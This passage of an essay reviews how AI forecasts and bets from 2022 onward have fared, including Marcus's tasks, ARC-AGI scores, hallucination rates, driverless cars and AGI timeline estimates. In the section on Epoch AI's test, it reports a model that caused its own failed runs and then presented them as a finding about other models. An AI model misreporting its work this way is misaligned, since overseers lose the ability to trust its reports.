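| Cooking | "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" | Open | Marcus |
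| Code | "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" | Open | Marcus, because of "bug-free" |
| Proofs | "take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and put them into "a symbolic form suitable for symbolic verification" | Open | Marcus's opponents, by a wide margin |

Musk did not take the bet. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced that the writer Vivek Wadhwa had matched the stake and that other backers had raised the total to $500,000. Musk had not replied by 7 June. According to Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, he also ignored two later offers of a million dollars, on newer predictions. Nothing suggests he has accepted the original terms since, so the five tasks remain Marcus's public predictions rather than a bet with Musk.

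In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three tasks. The 2022 terms did not include that condition, although they explained that one or two successes would not show generality. The change matters little now, because one general-purpose model can attempt everything on the list except the cooking.

#### Films and novels

The film prediction requires an accurate account of the characters, their conflicts and their motivations, but it does not include the word "reliably". In 2024 Google showed its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a 44-minute silent comedy by Buster Keaton, and the model could describe the plot and find the moment when someone takes a slip of paper from a pocket. This is weak evidence, because people have been writing about the film since 1924 and the model was probably trained on some of that writing. A fair test would use a new film on the day of its release.

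For novels, Marcus also wanted answers that go beyond the literal text. NoCha, a 2024 benchmark, comes close to the test he described. Readers of 67 recently published novels wrote pairs of similar statements about them, one true and one false, and a model got credit only if it judged both correctly. Random guessing would score 25%. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%, so it often understood the book but was far from reliable. In the more than two years since, models have learned to reason at length before they answer, and Marcus's prediction has to hold until 2029, so he will probably be wrong about both films and novels.

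#### Cooking in any kitchen

The cooking task extends a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Marcus argued that a household robot needs far more general ability than a self-driving car, because roads follow similar standards while every home has its own layout and dangers. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quotes him as doubting that general-purpose humanoid robots would exist at scale this decade.

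That prediction still looks right. Robots can now tidy kitchens they have never seen, but they often make mistakes, and cooking also involves knives, heat and food that changes as it cooks. In September 2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. Brooks gave no measurements, and a robot cook need not look human. Still, three years is a short time to get from tidying to cooking competently in any kitchen.

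#### Ten thousand lines of code

AI systems can now write programs as long as Marcus specified. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that a team of 16 Claude agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long, ten times the length Marcus specified, and could build the core of the Linux operating system. But the programs it produced ran slowly, and it still relied on an existing compiler for one step.

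A compiler is also an unusually convenient project for an agent, because programmers have already written thousands of tests for compilers. The agent can run the tests, see what fails and try again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* limits its claim to software engineering (SWE) work of this kind. Marcus, by contrast, required the program to come from a description in ordinary language or from "interactions with a non-expert user", who would not supply a set of tests. The model would have to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to tell what its user meant.

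The word "bug-free" makes the task harder than it sounds. To have an even chance of writing 10,000 lines without a bug, a programmer can make only about one mistake per 14,400 lines. Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* cites a rate of one bug per 2,000 lines in Microsoft's released software, which would leave about five in a program of this size. Most professional teams would therefore fail too. If the standard were the work of a good professional, AI might be close to meeting it already. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tried GPT-6 Astra on practical work before its release in September 2026 and called it a fully capable engineer. But Marcus's prediction, as he worded it, still looks likely to hold.

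#### Turning written proofs into checkable ones

Mathematicians leave out steps that their readers can fill in, and they cite results from other papers. To formalise a proof, someone has to write out every step in a language such as Lean so that a program can check it. This is slow work for people. In 2024 a team led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, with five years of funding. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, which he completed with Richard Taylor's help, is more than a hundred pages long and depends on decades of earlier mathematics.

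AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to a September headline linked in *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026). Few proofs would be harder to formalise. This does not quite refute the prediction, because "arbitrary" means that someone else chooses the proof. Fermat's theorem is also easy to state, since it says only that x^n + y^n = z^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In many papers, even translating the statement is risky, because a program can confirm that a formal proof is valid but not that the formal statement means what the author intended.

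A bet made in December 2024 sets out a better test. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks, with Brundage taking the side of AI. To pass the proof task, AI must correctly formalise all 20 of a set of papers from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time, and one that succeeds on 99% would pass 82% of the time. The papers may rely only on results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics or can be connected to them with a limited amount of extra reading, so passing requires high reliability but not knowledge of obscure background.

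Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which makes sense only if he was at least 91% confident. Their list keeps four of the 2022 tasks, drops cooking and adds much harder ones, such as writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number AI had solved was still "approximately zero". The Fermat headline appeared four days later, and a count of zero would now be hard to defend unless a task counts as solved only after a formal trial before the judges.

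The 2022 terms are easier to meet. Marcus would lose if AI managed the film, novel and proof tasks, even if it failed at cooking and writing bug-free code. He may well lose despite being right about those last two tasks, which are the most practical.

### An object on a pushed table

In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He said that no text explains this because it is so obvious to people, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

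LeCun's prediction failed. GPT-4 answered such questions easily about a year later, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI built GPT-4 to accept images as well as text, but a model doesn't need images to answer the question, since DeepSeek's R1 learned from text alone and handles it too.

LeCun was also wrong about what people have written down. Physics textbooks explain that friction carries an object along with the surface beneath it as long as

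acceleration ≤ μ × g

where μ measures the grip between the two surfaces and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With a μ of 0.4, the object stays in place until the table accelerates at more than about 3.9 metres per second squared. A harder jerk leaves it behind, which is how performers pull a cloth from under a set of dishes. A model can also pick up the ordinary case indirectly, from stories in which someone bumps a table and spills the drinks.

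LeCun and Browning's broader argument, that text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world, does not depend on the table example. But LeCun had chosen that example as something text could not possibly teach, and language models learned it from text within about a year. That should lower confidence in the next example of this kind.

### The bet on pictures

Marcus's complaint about the red and blue cubes was a complaint about composition, the ability to put the right objects in the right relations. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would master this by June 2025. They agreed on five descriptions:

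- a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

The model would make ten pictures for each description. Alexander would win if, for three of the five descriptions, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

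That September, Alexander announced that he had won his three-year bet in three months. His evidence was a set of pictures from Google's Imagen, which showed robots because Imagen did not generate people. Readers objected that several details were wrong. Edwin Chen, the head of the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff judge the pictures, and they agreed with the readers. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the full term. When it ended, Chen ruled that Alexander had won, with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o that matched the descriptions.

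Alexander's forecast therefore came true, though his first announcement was wrong under his own rules. The bet's terms were also generous. A model that draws a description correctly only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries, which gives it a 77% chance of succeeding on at least three of the five descriptions. Winning the bet could show that AI was able to compose a scene, but not that it would usually do so.

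### Games and puzzles that are new every time

Marcus took the 2021 NetHack contest as a sign that deep learning struggles with anything new. He did not predict how later systems would do at NetHack, so there is no forecast to score. The contest was also weaker evidence than he suggested, because the symbolic program that won by three to one did not come close to finishing the game either. When researchers tested language models on NetHack in late 2024, even the best made less than 2% progress.

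Newer models have done much better at Slay the Spire, another game that changes on every attempt. A player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower, and the route, cards and enemies differ each time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that, in six months, the best models had gone from struggling with the game to winning over 90% of attempts at the basic difficulty. This weakens the idea that a freshly generated game is a special obstacle, though it does not prove that the models would win at NetHack, which lasts far longer and punishes small mistakes more severely.

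The ARC-AGI tests measure the same weakness more directly. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google and a critic of the scaling view, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help much. In the third version, the solver instead explores small games without instructions.

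| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, grids | 5%, GPT-4o, 2024 | 87.5%, a preview of OpenAI's o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder grids | 3%, o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, games | Under 1%, leading models, March 2026 | 79%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |

Mowshowitz gives the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the one for Claude Fable 5.2. The first version of the test lasted about five years, while the third was mostly beaten in eight months. Chollet and his colleagues chose each new set of puzzles because models at the time could not solve them, so first scores were very low by design and gave forecasters little basis for predicting how long the test would last.

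Scores can also depend heavily on the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra could evidently solve the games in ARC-AGI-3, but nearly a third of its perfect score depended on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. When an employer gives a model an unfamiliar job, the conditions will usually be closer to the standard setup.

### Why one failure predicts so little

Sceptics went looking for mistakes, and anyone who looks long enough will find some. Suppose one model gets 1% of questions wrong and another gets 50% wrong. Someone who asks each model 300 questions has a 95% chance of finding at least one error from the better model and is practically certain to find one from the worse. A single mistake is therefore almost no help in telling the two apart. Marcus and Davis's juice story showed that GPT-3 could blunder badly, but to judge how often it did, the reader also needs to know how many stories they tried.

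A model may also fail because of how it was asked rather than because it lacks the ability. Gwern wrote in 2022 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A model that solves a problem once without luck or help had the ability, but one that fails might still have found the right answer with a better prompt or more time to reason. The later gains from having models write out their reasoning showed how much ability ordinary questions had not revealed.

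A third weakness of famous failures as evidence is that they get fixed first. People discuss them online, the discussion ends up in training data, and developers use them as tests. Current models correctly answer that cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it is safe to drink. Pinker expected larger GPT models to keep making the blunders Marcus and Davis found, and he was wrong about blunders as simple as this one. But success on such a well-known case is poor evidence that the models would do well on a new one.

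A claim about error rates avoids these problems. A tester picks the tasks before seeing any answers, counts every result and publishes the proportion that were wrong. If a model gets 8 of 100 tasks wrong, its true error rate on tasks of that kind is probably between 4% and 15%, and patching a single example doesn't change the estimate much. Marcus made a similar argument in his letter to Musk, writing that AI has plenty of data about everyday situations and very little about rare ones, so most of its mistakes would occur in the rare ones. That argument might still be true even if developers corrected every example he gave, because there are always more unusual situations than anyone can list.

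### False statements

One of the sceptics' best arguments was that models confidently make things up. Marcus's article in Nautilus described an OpenAI system, built partly to reduce such errors, that cited experts for the claim that eating a sock helps the brain recover from meditation. He did not predict how often later models would make things up or when they would stop, so his warning is too vague to score. The error rates since then are more informative.

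They have not fallen steadily. On an OpenAI test that asks about people, o1 gave false answers 16% of the time. Its successor o3, a better reasoner, did so 33% of the time. In September 2025 OpenAI researchers argued that the usual way of grading is partly to blame. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average. They proposed subtracting points for errors. If a wrong answer costs three points, guessing pays only when

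p − 3 × (1 − p) > 0

which means that the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its small models on a set of difficult factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model scored slightly higher on the usual measure, which counts only right answers, even though it made almost three times as many false statements. The newer model had no more knowledge, but it was much better at identifying questions it couldn't answer correctly. A model can therefore become more trustworthy without gaining knowledge, and the usual measure won't show that improvement.

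Users now disagree about how serious the problem is. Early in 2025, Marcus, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, counted such inventions, usually called hallucinations, among the faults he had foreseen. His example was a paper on tariffs by OpenAI's Deep Research tool that apparently contained invented numbers. In September 2026 he still put making things up first among machines' faults. Two months later, however, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, concluded that the remaining gaps in Claude Fable 5.2's abilities were no longer about simple errors or hallucinations.

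They may both be right, because a low error rate can still add up over a long document. If each statement in a report has a 99% chance of being true, a report with 100 statements has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. At 99.9%, the chance is still about 10%. A reader who asks short questions could go weeks without noticing an error, while a lawyer who has to vouch for every citation would still need to check them all.

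### Driverless cars

Driverless cars were the sceptics' standard example of work in which rare errors matter most. In his letter to Musk, Marcus guaranteed that Tesla would not sell level 5 self-driving cars, which can drive anywhere and in any conditions that a person could, in 2022 or 2023. Tesla had not sold one by the end of 2023, so the prediction held. It was a fairly safe prediction, because Musk had been promising since 2015 that self-driving cars would arrive within about two years.

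Gwern's prediction that self-driving cars would make no major progress by May 2024 failed, because Waymo's paid rides multiplied. Waymo's cars are level 4, which means they drive without a human driver but only in areas the company has prepared for. Gwern had expected the established companies to stay too cautious to use the newest methods, and thought a bold startup starting from scratch might be the one to succeed. Instead, Waymo, one of the oldest and most careful of the established companies, pulled ahead, and by April 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

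Waymo also has the accident record that Marcus's argument required. The insurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study, and the cars avoided some of the roads and weather that people have to drive in, but it is hard to attribute differences this large to those factors alone.

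Deaths are so rare that they require far more evidence. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a single death, because an equally dangerous car would have only a 5% chance of getting that far:

e^(−300/100) = 0.05

This is why we can't tell from a few dramatic crashes, or a few million safe miles, whether driverless cars are safe enough. Marcus was right that unusual situations were the main obstacle and that no company would overcome them everywhere by 2023. But Waymo has shown that a company can make such situations rare enough within limits it chooses, without a system that reasons about the world as a person does.

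### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Office work has no accident statistics, so Epoch AI tried to measure reliability by giving models its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his work, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test from October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as planning research, designing graphics and drafting short articles. People graded the results against a list of requirements for each task that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that the organisation could safely hand the task over to the model.

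The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones, so the score does not mean they could do 65% of the job. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. It could do each step on its own, but it did not notice that its own mistake had caused the result.

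Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, no higher than its predecessor had in October, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so the index didn't reflect a large difference in how well they do the organisation's work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which limits how far people can rely on them to check their own work. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

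The headline result is that no model met the standard on any task, but Epoch AI removes tasks once AI can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops solved tasks will keep showing failure until very late, even as AI takes over more of the work. Ho expects that by the end of the decade AI will be able to do the tasks he tried.

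## How the predicted dates for AGI have fared

Nobody can check Ho's expectation until the end of the decade, and most 2022 forecasts put AGI even later. Epoch AI compared the best-known forecasts of the time, including a survey of researchers, a model by the analyst Ajeya Cotra and Cotra's personal opinion.

| Forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2029 | 2059 |
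| Cotra's model | 2031 | 2052 |
| Samotsvety | 2024 | 2043 |
| Cotra's personal opinion | 2026 | 2040 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 2039 |

All the dates for a 50% chance of AGI are still in the future, so it is too early to judge these forecasts. Two of the dates for a 10% chance have passed without AGI and a third is about to, which is unsurprising given such a low probability.

Some evidence about the AGI forecasts is already available. Forecasters also gave dates for nearer milestones, two of them lost a bet, and many have since revised their AGI dates. We can check the milestones and the bet against events, but a revised date shows only that the forecaster's opinion changed, and the new opinion could be less accurate than the old one.

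### The survey of AI researchers

The 2059 date comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Of these, 738 answered at least some of the questions between June and August 2022, soon after Gato was released and a few months before ChatGPT.

The survey asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to consider what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt, ignore roles that require a human, such as jury service, and assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. This is a very high standard, since a machine that did all office work but couldn't wire a house would not meet it.

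Each respondent gave three pairs of probabilities and years, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2059, later corrected to 2060. Averaging can hide deep disagreement. If half of the respondents were sure of 2035 and the other half were sure of 2100, the average would stay at 50% from 2035 to 2100.

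#### How much the wording mattered

The survey asked other respondents almost the same question about jobs: when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Jobs are made up of tasks, so the two predicted dates should be close. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the results from all three rounds of the survey.

| Round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
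|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. People asked about occupations had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have considered whether employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

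The answers also depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 34 years, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities estimated 17 years. This gap suggests that many researchers had no settled date in mind. The fall from 2060 to 2047 is still informative because the survey combined both formats the same way each time. Even the longer 2023 estimate was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

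#### How the survey's milestones came out

The survey also asked about 32 nearer milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller. In the June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander judged that AI had already reached nine of them, all before the researchers' median dates. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

AI had already done three of the nine tasks before the survey began. For example, the AI system Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected AI to reach that standard in 2027. ChatGPT did five more within about three months of the survey's end, though respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. The survey counted a task as feasible if a well-funded laboratory could manage it within a year of deciding to try, so these five were probably already feasible when respondents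 answered.

Alexander found that no milestones came late, but this was inevitable, since the earliest median date was 2024. The order in which the researchers expected AI to reach the milestones is better evidence of how little they knew, because it barely matched the real order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. They expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't by mid-2023.

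The 2016 round had looked far more accurate, with six milestones reached early and six late. Alexander suspects that this was partly luck. If people say "about six years away" whenever they are asked about a hard but possible task, some of them will look prescient when the task happens to be achieved on time. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if forecasters had kept placing milestones the same number of years away.

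The 2023 round raises a similar doubt. The date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier, but the 32 milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Respondents seem to have changed their view of AGI much more than their view of particular tasks. They also put solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, in about 2050. In November 2026, AI was used to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The survey specified a solution without further human input, a condition the proof may not meet, but the forecast date was still far too late.

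### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a date instead of asking people for one. Her model estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, which she pictured as a system able to do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research.

1. Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take. Nobody knew, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors. One started from the computing power of a human brain. Another counted all the computation in animals' brains over the whole of evolution, about 10^45 operations. She gave each anchor a weight according to how plausible it seemed.
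2. She projected how fast effective compute would grow. This measure combines spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as many operations counts as much as twice the hardware.
3. She found the year when the available compute would match the requirement.

For a single requirement and a steady rate of growth, the calculation is:

years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth factor)

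Cotra had many possible requirements, so her model gave a probability for each year. It reached 50% in about 2052.

#### Why she moved to 2040

By August 2022, Cotra had moved her personal median from about 2050 to about 2040. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) lists her reasons roughly in order of importance. The first is that she had changed what she was forecasting, because she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough to transform the world. For example, if developers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, first building AI that sped up their own work tenfold would cut that to one year.

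New evidence played a smaller part. Deep learning had continued to improve, but her model already assumed it would. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected, and she was unsure how much weight to give that. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. At the model's overall growth rate, correcting this makes the predicted date less than two years earlier.

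Cotra's chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She worked out how strong the case for the change had to be by comparing the odds:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05

To justify the increase, everything she had seen and thought since 2020 would have to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. But part of the increase came from using a less demanding standard for transformative AI, so the factor of three doesn't reflect only evidence about the world.

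She also acknowledged the social pressures on her. A large revision would make her earlier work look worse, which might have discouraged her from making one. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she constantly heard that her dates were too late, though most people would have said they were too early.

#### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues that Cotra's premises held up but that one wrong input made her predicted date wrong. More compute kept improving AI, and she predicted the growth in spending and the fall in prices fairly well. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch AI's data shows a gain of about 200% a year. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she predicted that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

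The effect is easy to see if the gap to AGI is 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the distance Alexander mentions:

12 / log10(3.6) = 21.6 years

12 / log10(10.7) = 11.7 years

Counting from 2020, the first rate gives about 2042 and the second about 2032. This calculation leaves out the range of anchors, but a fuller one had a similar result. John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

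Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. In that study, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She lowered this rate because she thought researchers would make faster progress on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. Alexander points to later research suggesting the reverse, since an easy task leaves less room for improvement. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

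Alexander's diagnosis is convincing about the growth rates, because Epoch AI could measure them. No one has yet measured how much compute AGI needs, so half of the calculation remains untested. The premise that effective compute drives progress is also hard to refute, because one can count almost any new idea, including the reasoning training of 2024, as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Alexander notes that the corrected date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", but this only shows that it agrees with what people in the field now believe, which could be wrong.

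Cotra's shorter-range forecasts have been too high in some cases and too low in others. She found in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores in 2025 and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. In January 2026 she predicted what AI's software skills would be by the end of the year. According to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, those predictions already seemed "much too conservative" a month later.

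### What moved the Metaculus dates

Metaculus runs two popular questions about general AI. The easier one requires a system that can pass a US college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game. The tasks in the harder one include answering expert-level questions, passing programming interviews and assembling a Lego set. Both also require the system to pass a Turing test and explain its choices.

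The forecast for the easier question started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, and then rose by about 15 years for no reason that Alexander could identify. It fell sharply again around April 2022, when Google published PaLM, and Gato followed in May. By Alexander's account, Metaculus's AGI dates were in the late 2030s and early 2040s in 2020, and in the late 2020s or early 2030s by the end of the spring 2022 drop. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected them. Epoch AI's figure of 2039 is later, so "the Metaculus date" is ambiguous without the question and month.

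PaLM mostly confirmed a scaling trend that forecasters already knew about. One of them explained in the comments that the result, though predictable, removed uncertainty. Removing uncertainty can justify changing a forecast, but it is harder to justify moving the predicted date 20 years earlier, then 15 years later, then earlier again. Forecasters should not be able to predict which way news will move their forecasts. If they expect to give AGI by 2040 a 50% chance next year, whatever happens in the meantime, they should give it 50% today.

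Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, offered a simpler explanation. Dramatic releases prompt people to revisit their forecasts, and they change them partly because they have thought harder. He had not updated his own forecast on the question for two years before returning to it that spring. If he is right, the timing of the drop in predicted dates reflects when people paid attention as much as how important PaLM and Gato were.

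### Musk's dates

Musk's 2022 forecast of AGI by 2029 is still open, though he didn't define AGI. In May 2024, asked how long AGI would take, he answered "Next year". That prediction failed, since AGI did not arrive in 2025. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reports that he then told xAI staff that they could achieve it within a couple of years, perhaps as soon as 2026. The word "could" makes this prediction too vague to score.

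Musk's later dates are weak evidence about his first one. He founded xAI in 2023, after making his 2029 forecast, so his later predictions also helped promote a company that was raising money. The 2029 date could still be right.

Like Musk, one LessWrong member expected too much too soon. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) checks a list of predictions the member posted in 2022. One was that by the end of 2023 a "weak" AGI would be able to play a randomly chosen computer game well enough to earn an achievement. The author gave this an F because AI still couldn't quite do it in 2025, and concluded that the list had generally assumed faster progress than occurred.

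### The bet against short timelines

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong claimed a greater than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu responded in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* by offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven listed achievements would happen by a deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, or three to one in their favour for 1 January 2030. Barnett later explained why most of the conditions were easier than he had thought.

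| Achievement | Barnett's view in hindsight |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every MMLU subject | The trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run that uses 10^30 operations or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would get there in about three and a half years |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on competition problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Some incorrect programs pass its tests |
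| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | He may have overestimated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed | Still looks hard |
| Tesla cars that make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet even as he made it. At those odds, he and Tamay Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. With a 40% chance, their average profit would have been:

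0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500 = $300

Someone may therefore offer a bet because they think the odds are good, even if they don't expect to win. This also weakened the bet as a reply to the original post, because a person who gave dangerous AI by 2029 a 30% chance could consistently refuse to bet at odds that required a 75% chance of two of the seven achievements.

The bet lasted less than two years. Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Neither had lost under the rules yet, but conceding was very probably right. Their prediction failed because AI's later results on MATH and its Olympiad gold both came before the 2026 deadline.

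They lost a bet about benchmarks, though, and Barnett had said from the start that there was a huge gap between good benchmark scores and large economic effects. After Minerva's record on MATH, he gave himself only a 50% chance of winning by 2026, but brought his date for AGI forward by just a few years. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, and when he finally read the problems, he found that many were simple. By 2023, his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought that transformation was most likely to happen in the 2030s, but the possibility of regulation or war pushed his median later.

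People rarely bet on AGI, partly because a later payout may be worthless to someone who expects a catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided this problem by having Caplan pay in advance. If the world has not ended by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky returns the money along with Caplan's winnings.

### Dates given in late 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo helps run, brought its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually every intellectual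 task by the end of 2027.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in 2025.

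Kokotajlo's own dates show that a single revision can prove little. The table gives his medians, except in the last row, which gives the whole group's shared forecast. The milestones in the last three rows are narrower than AGI.

| When he gave it | What would arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Mid-2028 |
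| August 2026 | AI that can replace its researchers | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace its researchers | Probably 2027 |

A reader who treated each of Kokotajlo's new dates as more accurate than the last would have moved away from 2027 and then most of the way back. If AGI arrives in 2027, the date he gave in 2022 will have been more accurate than the ones he gave after three more years of evidence. If it doesn't, he may have been right to choose a later date in 2025 and wrong to move it back.

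Predicted dates for AGI normally move somewhat later as years pass without it. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 spreads the probability of AGI evenly over the 40 years from 2023 to 2062, which gives a median at the end of 2042. If four years pass without AGI and nothing else changes, the remaining probability covers 36 years and the median moves to the end of 2044. A forecaster whose median has moved earlier since 2022 has therefore changed their model by more than the difference between the two dates suggests.

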